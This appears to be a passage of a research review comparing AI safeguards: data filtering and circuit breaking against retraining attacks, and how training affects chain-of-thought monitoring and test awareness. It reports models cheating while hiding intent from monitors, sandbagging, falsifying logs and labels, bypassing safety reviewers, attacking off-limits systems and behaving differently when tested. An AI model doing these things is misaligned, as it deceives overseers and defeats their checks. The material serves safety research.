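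Engineers apply circuit breaking to a model that has already been trained. Like representation engineering, it works on the model's internal activity instead of its answers. Engineers train the model so that text on a dangerous subject produces activity unrelated to what it produced before, while activity on harmless text stays the same. The model then becomes incoherent whenever the subject comes up. One variant adds latent adversarial training, in which engineers disturb the model's internal activity to provoke the unwanted behavior and train the model not to produce it.

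Circuit breaking blocks the use of knowledge but leaves it in the weights, so retraining can quickly make it usable again. Someone who retrains a filtered model instead has to teach it the subject.

### Scores for each safeguard and for the pair

The researchers measured knowledge with public multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves but related to dangerous biology. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original set, so the researchers dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, the model rated each option separately, so it could not compare them.

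EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and published the scores on its *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* model page. The table shows scores for the strict filter and the basic form of circuit breaking, with no attack on the model. The last column averages four tests of general ability.

| Safeguard | Options shown together | Options rated separately | Average | General ability |
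|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| Data filtering | 35.4% | 24.4% | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| Circuit breaking | 29.5% | 29.1% | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Both | 25.0% | 26.1% | 25.6% | 52.6% |

If each percentage point above 25% counts as one unit of harm, the unprotected model has 14.7 units. Filtering alone averts 9.8 of them, circuit breaking alone averts 10.4, and the two together avert 14.1. That is less than the sum of their separate effects, about 20, so the two are substitutes here. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model averts only 4.3 more units.

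Two safeguards this effective always look like substitutes when their effects are measured as absolute reductions in harm. Measured as ratios, they look more like complements. Filtering alone cuts the score above chance by a factor of 3 and circuit breaking alone by a factor of 3.4, so the two together would cut it by a factor of about 10 if their effects were independent. Together they cut it by a factor of 26. But that figure depends on a remaining score of 0.6 points above chance, and the sampling error is about one point, so it is weak evidence that the combination does better than independent effects would.

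With the variant that adds latent adversarial training, the filter barely changes the average, which is 25.93% without it and 25.87% with it. A developer who tested only plain questions would conclude that one of the two safeguards was redundant.

The safety tax also depends on the variant. The pair in the table lowers general ability by 3.5 points, more than the 2.5 points by which the two safeguards lower it separately. The pair with latent adversarial training scored slightly higher than the unprotected model.

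Filtering may reduce harmful capabilities less in other settings. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This lowered accuracy above chance on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, compared with 67% on a different test for the strict filter in the table.

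### Retraining and supplied documents

The two safeguards differ much more under attack. In the longest test, O'Brien and colleagues retrained the models on about 24,000 scientific papers related to the test questions, for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. According to a companion article, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered models' scores rose but stayed noticeably below the unprotected model's. Models with circuit breaking scored as high as the unprotected model after a little retraining. Even retraining on harmless encyclopedia text quickly defeated circuit breaking, but it did not change the filtered models' scores.

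A run of 10,000 steps is long compared with earlier tests, but it took only about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues therefore expect suitable text, not computing power, to be the main obstacle for an attacker. The papers and questions they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to assemble. In the conference version of *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) also retrained models on 80,000 of the documents that the filter had removed. This raised scores less than the same amount of text from the papers did, so the main test had used the stronger of the two attacks. They expect an attacker with everything the filter removed to do better.

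When the prompt supplies the relevant facts, the ranking reverses and circuit breaking works better than filtering. The researchers had an AI model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then tested the models with and without the abstract in the prompt. Without it, the filtered models did little better than guessing. With it, they did nearly as well as the unprotected model, because filtering keeps facts out of the training data but doesn't stop a model from using facts in the prompt. Filtered models that also had circuit breaking mostly failed to answer even with the abstract, because circuit breaking disrupts how the model processes the subject, wherever the facts come from.

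The next table summarizes the results under attack, which the researchers published mainly as charts.

| Threat | Data filtering | Circuit breaking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example questions and answers in the prompt | Helps | Helps more | Strongest |
| Automated search for a prompt | Better of the two on average | Weaker | About the same as filtering |
| Interference with internal activity | Better in one test format | Better in the other | Strongest |
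| Retraining on biology papers | Mostly holds | Soon fails | Holds, perhaps slightly better than filtering |
| Documents supplied in the prompt | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Retraining, then supplied documents | Fails | Fails | Fails |

### From coverage to complementarity

O'Brien and colleagues call the two safeguards complementary because each resists a threat that defeats the other. This implies that together they cover more threats than either does alone, but it does not imply that they prevent more harm than the sum of their separate effects.

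Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 units of harm come from people who can only retrain the model and 50 from people who can only supply documents. Filtering stops 80% of the harm from retraining and none from documents, while circuit breaking stops 80% of the harm from documents and none from retraining. Each averts 40 units alone, and together they avert 80. The pair covers both threats, but neither safeguard makes the other more valuable. Against a fixed stream of attacks, no pair of safeguards can avert more than the sum of what each averts alone.

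Now suppose that every attacker can use either route and picks the one that works. Neither defense averts anything alone, because attackers get around filtering by supplying documents and around circuit breaking by retraining the model. Together the defenses still avert 80 units, so they are complements in the strict sense, for the same reason as the locks on a house with two doors.

This assumes that an attacker uses one route or the other. No model in the study withstood an attack that used both, by retraining the model and then giving it the relevant text. If a share c of the attackers can do this, the pair averts only

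80 × (1 − c)

units. It averts 40 if half of them can combine the routes and none if all of them can.

For public weights, c may be high. Anyone who can retrain a model can usually also paste a document into a prompt, which takes less skill. People who can't retrain a model can download a copy that someone else has retrained. The experiment therefore supports the claim of coverage much better than the claim that the two safeguards are strict complements against a capable attacker.

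The harm from the combined attack depends on how much the model helps beyond what the documents already provide. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the information with a search tool could also read it without the model, so the model may add little. This is less reassuring for a novice who has the documents but can't understand them without help.

### Harms that filtering does not reach

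Filtering seems to limit harmful knowledge but not harmful behavior that needs no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also tested two smaller models that another team had trained, one on ordinary data and one on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to retrain into complying with harmful requests, and when the prompt included examples of compliance, it complied substantially more often than the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking worked on both models. For this kind of harm, filtering adds little protection beyond circuit breaking and can create a new vulnerability.

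The researchers suggest that a model needs precise facts to explain a laboratory technique, and that those facts appear in a small part of the training data. A model can be abusive or compliant without them. Some exposure to harmful text may even help a model recognize and resist it.

The researchers also tried a third safeguard, adding biology papers that an AI model had rewritten to be wrong to the training data. They reasoned that false beliefs might make a model even safer than ignorance does. The false papers made retraining slightly less effective on one test, but often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false papers made the models more familiar with the subject, and so better at exploiting clues in the questions.

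### Follow-up tests in 2026

The original experiment used small models that could not hold a conversation and knew less biology than other open models of their size. The same team also designed both the filter and the attacks, so the results may overstate resistance to tampering. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of standard tampering tests for open-weight models, cites a finding that developers often report defenses that resist thousands or tens of thousands of retraining steps, but that the best defenses last only several hundred when other teams attack them.

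Evidence for the basic effect of filtering also comes from models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that removing viral proteins from the training data made models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters worse at predicting viral proteins but not others. The effect was stronger in larger models, which is encouraging because a larger model might have been better at filling the gap from related data.

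Casper and colleagues, several of whom co-wrote the original study, report more mixed results across the field. Filtering appears to build durable safeguards when it removes whole areas of science, but not when it removes narrower topics. OpenAI applied one form of filtering to its gpt-oss models and found it ineffective. Developers rarely disclose how much data they removed, so it is hard to tell why one filter works and another fails.

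The most direct challenge came in October 2026, when Rosati, Carbo and colleagues retrained the original filtered and unfiltered models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They first rescaled some of the weights, which left each model's answers unchanged but altered how fast it learned. The rescaling takes little compute and no extra data.

| Model | Updates needed for 60% accuracy on the training material | Accuracy on other material after 293 updates |
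|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 125 | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 150 | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 125 | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 225 | 42.7% |

With rescaling, the filtered model learned the training material as fast as the unfiltered one. An unfiltered model, which had seen all the dangerous text, could also be made to look more resistant than a filtered one.

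In their introduction, Rosati and colleagues call the original resistance an artifact of how the weights were scaled, but their results support a narrower claim, and they limit their conclusion to these runs and this amount of retraining. They ran each test three times for 293 updates, while the original study went to 10,000 steps. On material outside the training set, rescaling closed about 9 points of the 15-point gap between the two models. The remaining 6 points could be due to chance or a lasting effect of filtering. The experiment shows that early learning speed is a poor measure of what filtering removed, but it does not show that the gap at 10,000 steps would disappear.

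Rosati and colleagues also prove that removing information does not by itself guarantee slow relearning. In their simplest example, the input x is +1 or −1, the correct answer is x, and the model outputs a·x. If a = 0, the output is always zero and contains no information about the answer. But the squared-error loss is ½(a − 1)², so a single training step of size 1 moves a from 0 to 1 and makes every answer correct. A filtered language model may similarly lack dangerous knowledge but be partly prepared to learn it quickly, since ordinary biology includes many of the concepts that dangerous biology uses.

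They did not test the models that combined filtering with circuit breaking. Circuit breaking already fails against long retraining, so only filtering protects the combined models there. If rescaling does speed up long retraining, it weakens that remaining protection.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which appeared a month later, still ranks filtering among the most durable defenses. It recommends combining filtering with other defenses, because a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. The evidence supports that advice, but it does not establish a fixed number of retraining steps that filtering's protection can reliably withstand.

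### Partners that need the developer's control

Unlearning methods are meant to remove knowledge from a model after training. They could in principle remove what a data filter missed, but like circuit breaking, they are vulnerable to retraining. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) presents a new method that, like earlier ones, does not resist full retraining. In a single comparison, Rosati and colleagues found that a small language model needed 280 steps to recover a skill they had removed, but only 25 after rescaling. Adding unlearning to circuit breaking would therefore do little against someone who can retrain the weights.

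With the new unlearning method, a developer who keeps the weights private can save the change that removed the knowledge and reapply it after a customer retrains the model on the developer's servers. This doesn't help with a public or stolen model, because whoever retrained it has no reason to reapply the change.

Filtering can also be combined with access controls when a company keeps the weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could keep sensitive biology in a separate database and let the model consult it only for trusted users. The model's ability to use supplied documents, which is a gap in the defenses of an open-weight model, would then let a vaccine researcher get help that other users can't. This arrangement also limits what a thief could do with the weights alone, provided that the company protects the database separately.

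## What alignment training does to monitoring and evaluations

Outsiders can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model by retraining it. A developer's own training can also weaken safeguards, including ones outside the model. Monitors and tests depend on what a model writes while it reasons and how it acts when it recognizes a test, and alignment training can change both.

Training can conflict with a monitor because the monitor may catch a smaller share of misbehavior once training has changed the model. Suppose a model would do 100 units of harm and a monitor misses 20% of it, so the monitor alone averts 80 units. Training alone cuts the harm to 40 units. If the monitor still misses 20% of what remains, the two together avert 92 units. But if training also makes the remaining misbehavior harder to see and the miss rate rises to 60%, 24 units get through. The two together then avert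 76 units, less than the monitor alone.

Training here divides misbehavior by 2.5, so training and the monitor together beat the monitor alone only if the miss rate grows by a factor of less than 2.5, from 20% to below 50%.

### What a model writes before it answers

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives two reasons why a monitor can learn from this text. On hard tasks, the model needs the text as working memory, because current models can carry out only a limited number of steps in a row without writing something down. On easier tasks, the model doesn't need the text but tends to write out its reasoning anyway. The second reason is weaker, because training can remove this habit without making the model less capable.

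Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behavior more likely. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the reasoning is under little pressure to look good. Korbak and colleagues note that models about to exploit a flaw in a task have written things like "Let's hack". To be useful to a monitor, the reasoning must be understandable and contain the steps that led to the answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls these properties legibility and coverage.

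### Training against the monitor

A developer whose monitor catches a model cheating may want to use the monitor's verdict as a training signal. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI examined this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (March 2025). Their monitor caught more misbehavior when it could read the model's reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions. Penalizing the reasoning it flagged helped at first, but with more training the model learned to misbehave without revealing its intent, and the monitor no longer detected the misbehavior.

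Suppose a coding model cheats in 20 of 100 attempts and admits it in its reasoning in 19 of those 20. A penalty on flagged reasoning at first applies to almost all the cheating, so cheating becomes rarer. But the one unmentioned cheat still earns the full reward. On tasks where an honest solution is hard to find, cheating without mentioning it now earns more reward than anything else the model does, so training makes it more common. Flags were a good measure of cheating only while training didn't depend on them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

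Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced a model of this kind in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. They trained a small open-weight model to pass the programming tests it could see while evading a monitor that read its reasoning. The resulting model's solutions often failed hidden tests, and a monitor flagged only 1.4% of these cheating solutions.

Developers have also applied such pressure by accident. OpenAI found that some of the automated graders used to train its recent models could read the chain of thought. At Anthropic, a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward during the training of Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the error went unnoticed for a long time, and a separate, smaller exposure also affected Opus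 4.6.

OpenAI investigated and concluded that the exposure probably did little damage. Access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees, and estimates that this evidence removes about 80% of the added concern. The remaining concern is about effects too narrow for these measurements to detect.

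The affected grader scored 1.5% of the training episodes for one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of those episodes, and the grader penalized it only then, the penalty would apply to about 15 episodes in a million, too few to move an average. The training run is so large that the model could still learn to stop mentioning the wish. Redwood Research estimates a roughly 3% chance that something like this happened.

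Even then, a monitor would probably still catch the model if its reasoning led to a damaging action. But the developer would lose early evidence that the model has bad goals. The same training can therefore leave a monitor useful for blocking actions but much less useful for deciding whether to trust a model.

### Reasoning can lose its value without a monitor in training

Training can make a model's reasoning harder to monitor even if developers keep the monitor's verdict out of the reward. Korbak and colleagues point out that rewarding pleasant final answers can also shape the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. A length penalty can remove steps that a monitor needs. Redwood Research notes that developers sometimes train new models on text from older ones, which may pass on habits of concealment.

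Yan and Hewitt (2026) show in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that a badly chosen reward is enough to make a model's chain of thought harder to monitor. They trained three open-weight models on three tasks, once with a reward that matched the instructions and once with one that didn't. In one task, the prompt set a word limit but the reward went to answers that exceeded it. Models learned to write up to three times the limit while their reasoning was still mainly about staying within it.

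With the mismatched rewards, 87% of responses violated the intent of the task, compared with 5% under the correct rewards. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the violations on average. The models' reasoning was still about the prompt, while their answers followed the reward. No monitor was used in training, so training gave the models no incentive to evade one.

These rewards contradicted the instructions more obviously than most real mistakes would, and a developer might notice a model that ignores every word limit. But alignment training also relies on imperfect rewards, and a subtle error in them could teach a model something its developer didn't intend while its reasoning still appears to follow instructions.

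### Training that makes reasoning more informative

Training can also improve what a monitor has to work with. Anwar and colleagues reward a model when its reasoning helps to predict its own output. For a prompt x, the model produces n pairs of reasoning z and output o. The reward for one pair is

(1/|o|) × [log p(o | x, z) − log((1/n) Σₖ p(o | x, zₖ))],

where |o| is the length of the output and the sum runs over all n pieces of reasoning. Suppose there are four, and an output has probability 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after each of the others. Its average probability is 0.35, so the term in brackets is log(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If the output is equally likely whichever reasoning comes before it, the term is zero.

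A model could earn this reward by inventing a private code in which, for example, a remark about the weather means it is about to cheat. Anwar and colleagues therefore penalize the model for changing which outputs follow a given piece of reasoning. They also concentrate training on the less informative reasoning, because reasoning could be informative on average but still opaque in a few cases.

Applying the method to the model that had learned to evade its monitor raised the share of cheating solutions that a monitor flagged from 1.4% to 37.4%, while false alarms on other solutions rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Longer reasoning does not explain the gain, because the monitor flagged only 3.9% of cheating solutions from a model trained simply to write equally long reasoning.

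Without the penalty on private codes, the monitor flagged 54.5% of cheating solutions but also 20.1% of the others. Given 100 cheating solutions and 1,000 others, it would produce about 55 correct flags and 201 false ones. With the penalty, it would produce 37 correct flags and 39 false ones, so a reviewer would have 76 flags to check instead of 256.

If the model had kept cheating exactly as often, this training would have been a pure complement to the monitor: it would have had no value alone but would have made the monitor far more effective. In practice, the training also changed the model's behavior somewhat, and the model with the penalty produced the largest share of correct solutions. A model's reasoning can be informative either because the model reveals what it was already doing or because it starts doing something else.

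One drawback of making reasoning easier to monitor is that it gets longer, which takes more time and money. Anwar and colleagues trained another model, GPT-OSS-120B, to write less, and its reasoning on difficult science questions became less monitorable. Their method recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the saving in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss and kept 73% of the saving, a much worse trade-off.

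Yan and Hewitt tried a different approach to faulty rewards, which makes misbehavior easier to see but does not stop it. They showed a language model responses from earlier training, along with their rewards, and had it guess what was being rewarded. They then put that guess in the prompt while training a new model. The new model learned to mention the actual reward, writing for instance that it needed a "buggy solution". Monitorability rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure.

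### Tests that a model recognizes

Tests before release have a similar weakness. They can show how a model behaves under test, but the developer wants to know how it will behave in use. If a model recognizes a test in a share a of runs, misbehaves at rate p in those runs and at rate q in the rest, the test measures

a·p + (1 − a)·q.

Suppose the model never misbehaves when it recognizes the test, q is 10%, and training raises a from 20% to 90% without changing q. The measured rate falls from 8% to 1%, although the model is no safer in ordinary use. A developer that releases only models scoring below 2% would reject the original model but release the trained one, so training and testing together do worse than testing alone.

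OpenAI and the evaluation organization Apollo Research studied this problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). OpenAI's o3 model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that a scenario looked like an alignment test. They found that this awareness affected how often the model misbehaved.

A follow-up, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), examined a stretch of o3's training that aimed only at capabilities and came before any alignment training. Over that stretch, the share of alignment-test runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, so alignment training cannot be the only cause of this awareness.

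They also measured "metagaming", a broader habit of reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario. The table compares o3 late in capabilities training with the released model, which had also gone through alignment training.

| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misbehavior before | Misbehavior after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting that a coding task is impossible | 62.1% | 58.3% | n/a | n/a |
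| Not underperforming on purpose | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Not falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell whether the large apparent success in the last row meant that o3 had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. In the middle row, the test worked as intended, exposing a failure that remained after alignment training.

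Probes of internal activity suggest that models often represent the difference between a test and ordinary use without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open-weight models. In all six, a probe distinguished test prompts from real users' prompts better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to an honesty test gave no sign of awareness of being tested, and the probe's score for a prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention it.

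The probe may partly respond to style, because benchmark questions don't read like ordinary chats. But when Heidari and colleagues pushed four models' internal activity toward the "test" side, the models made more remarks about being tested. In two models with published versions from each stage of training, the internal distinction existed before any fine-tuning and became clearer when developers trained the models on example answers.

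### How much awareness changes the result

The most direct way to estimate how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior is to change only that awareness. Researchers at Anthropic tried this with Claude Opus 4.6 by suppressing its internal representation of being tested. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that this modestly increased some kinds of misbehavior. The estimate is rough because the intervention can miss part of the awareness or disturb other thoughts.

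Researchers can also tell a model outright that it is being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), researchers did this with 20 models, and the models' judgments about war changed. This measures the effect of an obvious cue, but the cues in real tests are usually subtler.

An easier method is to discard the runs in which a model mentions the test and compare the rest. But this keeps runs in which the model recognizes the test without saying so, and the discarded runs may differ from the rest in other ways. For example, the scenarios that tempt models to misbehave may also be the ones that look most artificial.

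*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a model that behaves differently under test because it is fragile from one that does so strategically to satisfy a different objective. No amount of behavioral data from a single test is enough to tell them apart.

A model that recognizes a test can look either safer or more dangerous than it is. It can look more dangerous because a model that believes a scenario is fake may do something it would avoid if real people could be harmed.

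### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a model that behaves better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but whose reasoning reveals less.

| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to get around a safety reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Tries to get around a warning or access error | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks off-limits systems during very hard security tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
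| Serious misbehavior flagged in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Mentions being evaluated in simulated coding work | 2.8% | 9.6% |
| Follows instructions about how its reasoning should look | 16.1% | 60.9% |

The last row covers reasoning of similar length, between 750 and 1,250 tokens. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to shape it for a monitor.

The fourth row is weaker evidence that alignment improved than the first three, which count what the model did. In the fourth, OpenAI judged misbehavior partly by reading the chain of thought, and Astra's tends to be shorter and is sometimes empty. Flags would fall just as much if the model misbehaved as often as before but the monitor caught 53% less of it.

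When OpenAI removed the simulated tasks in which either model mentioned being evaluated, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, slightly better than the 53% reduction across all tasks. The awareness that the models mentioned therefore doesn't explain the gap, but awareness they didn't mention could still account for some of it.

Apollo Research also tested Astra. In one scenario, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of runs at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. If half of the 10,000 runs were clean only because Astra recognized the test, the rate in the other half would be 0.34%. About 99.5% of runs would have to be clean for that reason for the rate in the remaining runs to match Sol's.

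That is not far-fetched, because the runs repeat one scenario, and a model that silently recognizes it once may do so nearly every time. Apollo Research concluded that, with so much awareness and only three days of testing, the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence either way. That is reasonable, although the comparison with Sol shows that something changed.

It is harder to say whether alignment training made Astra less monitorable. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the model's reasoning. Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, as did its ability to solve problems without writing anything down. Greater capability may therefore be the main cause of the drop in monitorability, and better alignment may only have coincided with it.

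The overall risk depends on whether the improvement in behavior outweighs the loss of visibility. If Astra misbehaves about half as often as Sol, as the flags suggest, undetected misbehavior rises only if the monitor's miss rate more than doubles, for instance from 10% to above 21%. A developer might reasonably accept a smaller loss of visibility. Korbak and colleagues likewise allow that supervising a model's reasoning could be justified if it greatly improved alignment and reduced monitorability only slightly.

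Monitors that also see the model's actions limit the loss. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read the reasoning still did much better than those that saw only actions. When OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out hidden sabotage, a sensitive monitor with access to everything caught almost all of it. Astra scored higher than Sol with monitors that saw only actions, but in one test this was because Astra hid confidential figures more clumsily, and developers can't rely on that clumsiness.

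Other recent models also combine good test results with frequent awareness of being tested. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 improves on Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures but mentions being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models. Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos 5 has significant awareness of being evaluated, which it does not always put into words.

### Keeping some checks out of training

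The usual remedy is to hold back some monitors and tests from training. OpenAI built the tests in the first two rows of the table after it finished training Astra. In its tests of resistance to harmful prompts, half the prompts came from an automated attacker that had supplied no training data. Good results on such tests are better evidence that training taught the model a general lesson.

Fresh tests also show where training has failed. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated security challenges where internet access seemed to be available by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The model often considered that the setting might be simulated, so the rate in real use could be lower. The result still gives the developer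 a specific weakness to work on and a partial fix, which is to write clearer instructions. Training and testing are complements when test results guide the next round of training in this way.

But once a developer trains on that scenario, a good score on it is no longer strong evidence of how the model behaves in other scenarios, so someone has to build a new test. Checks can also influence training without being part of the reward. Korbak and colleagues warn that if developers use a monitor to find and repair flaws in their training tasks, they may gradually select for models whose reasoning the monitor doesn't flag.

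A held-out check should also differ from the checks used in training, or a model that has learned to satisfy the training checks will satisfy the held-out one too. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) trains models to be more monitorable using judgments from a Qwen model, then evaluates them with three other monitors, two of which come from different developers. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that that model's evaluators came largely from its own model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

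Keeping checks out of training makes it harder to fix the problems they find. When a monitor flags dangerous reasoning, the developer has to look for the cause, such as a faulty reward, instead of training the model against the monitor. If the reasoning has already become less informative, the developer may have to return to an earlier version of the model and lose whatever it has learned since. A competitor who trains on every available signal may get better scores sooner, but would have no monitor that was kept out of training to check what those scores mean.

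## Whether better safeguards lead AI developers to take more risk

Most of the comparisons so far have been about how much harm a safeguard prevents from a given model, with the model's capabilities and release date held fixed. But better safeguards may lead a developer to release a more capable model, or to release it sooner, and the added risk could offset some or all of the benefit.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) distinguishes two ways people respond to incentives of this kind. They can change their care level, such as how cautiously they drive each mile, or their activity level, such as how many miles they drive. An AI developer could likewise test each release less thoroughly, or build and release more.

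### The climber and the chalk

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024), Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that safety measures may increase danger. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. Without it she will soon fall and break a few bones, but with it she will climb higher first, and the fall may kill her. Giving her the chalk would be wrong, even though it makes each move safer.

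Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. We should not do what we expect to make things worse.

If this argument is right, we should not adopt the safety measures. The argument does not apply to sterile surgical instruments or locked front doors, because these don't help scalpels or burglars become more dangerous over time. Cappelen and his co-authors treat the argument as a puzzle, in which reasoning that looks sound leads to a conclusion that is hard to believe.

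They sort the possible replies into three groups. Optimists deny that failure is certain, because safety may improve faster than danger grows. Mitigators accept that failure will come but deny that a later failure must be worse, because other measures can limit the damage. Holists look beyond the first failure and may hope that people learn from it, that the benefits of AI outweigh it, or that preventing small disasters is worthwhile even if a large one is inevitable.

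Cappelen and his co-authors raise three objections to these replies. Every safeguard depends on fallible people, rules and devices, which limits its reliability. Near-perfect safety also takes fine control, which doing damage does not require. Even if safety keeps pace with danger on average, danger will sometimes get ahead by chance, and the later that happens, the greater the damage.

Cappelen and his co-authors illustrate one holist reply with a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack fifteen times as deadly, but it is clearly the right thing to do. They classify holism as a challenge to the third premise, but the example undermines the second, because the world is better off even though the first disaster is larger. They reply to the holist that AI is less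 predictable than this terrorist, and that losing the village might lead to precautions that save the town.

As that reply shows, the argument works only if an early failure changes what happens afterwards. Suppose that AI grows more powerful for ten years, that a failure in year t does t units of harm, and that after the tenth year developers know how to prevent failures. Better safeguards lower the chance of a failure in each year.

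| Yearly chance of failure | Average year of first failure, with no time limit | Expected harm in ten years if the first failure ends development | Expected harm in ten years if development continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.0 | 27.5 |
| 10% | 10 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Cappelen and his co-authors make the comparison in the second column, where safeguards always look harmful. Over ten years, cutting the yearly chance of failure from 50% to 10% raises the expected harm by half if the first failure ends development. If developers carry on after a failure, the same safeguards cut the harm by 80%. Much better safeguards than these reduce harm in both cases, because they make any failure within the ten years unlikely, and the first premise is then false.

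A disaster that killed 10,000 people would probably slow AI development but might not stop it. Developers can also learn from failures that hurt nobody, such as a test in which a model breaks its rules, so tests and monitors let them learn sooner and without deaths. In their climbing analogy, Cappelen and his co-authors concede that fixing handles to the rock might be a good idea, because handles make a fall less likely and give a falling climber something to grab. A monitor that blocks an attack and alerts staff who can shut the model down is more like a handle than like chalk, which only improves the climber's grip.

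One part of the argument survives these objections. Cappelen and his co-authors suggest that AI that seems safe will attract more money, which will speed up the development of dangerous AI. Whether that happens depends on how developers respond to better safeguards, especially when they have rivals.

### A race between two states

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models this response for two states competing for a decisive military or political advantage. In each period, a state can deploy a technology that it doesn't yet fully understand, or wait and perhaps learn more. If it deploys, it can choose the most capable version it can build, which improves its chances of winning but raises the risk of a disaster for both sides, or a less capable version that it understands better. A state that comes to fully understand the technology wins without any risk of disaster.

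Each state's payoff is 0 if it wins, −100 if there is a disaster, and somewhere between −100 and 0 if it loses. Stafford and colleagues define the enmity between the states as the payoff from losing divided by the payoff from a disaster.

In an example using the values from Stafford and colleagues' charts, two states are each one step short of full knowledge. An attempt with the restrained version wins 45% of the time, causes a disaster 5% of the time and otherwise has no effect. An attempt with the full version has no effect only 5% of the time. If both states deploy the same version, the order is random, and the second state gets a turn only if the first attempt has no effect. After each period, each state has a 25% chance of reaching full knowledge.

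Let δ be the chance that an attempt causes a disaster, σ the chance that it has no effect, and α the chance of reaching full knowledge. The chance that the race ends in disaster is

δ(1 + σ) / (1 − σ²(1 − α)²).

The numerator is the chance that either state's attempt causes a disaster in one period. The denominator accounts for repetition, since the states face the same choice again only if both attempts have no effect and neither state reaches full knowledge. The table applies the formula to the version that both states choose. Where the model allows several stable outcomes, the table uses the safest, as Stafford and colleagues do.

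| Disaster risk of one attempt with the full version | Total risk at enmity 0.3 | Total risk at enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 8.7% (both use the restrained version) | 23.1% (both use the full version) |
| 15% | 15.8% (both use the full version) | 15.8% (both use the full version) |
| 8% | 8.4% (both use the full version) | 8.4% (both use the full version) |

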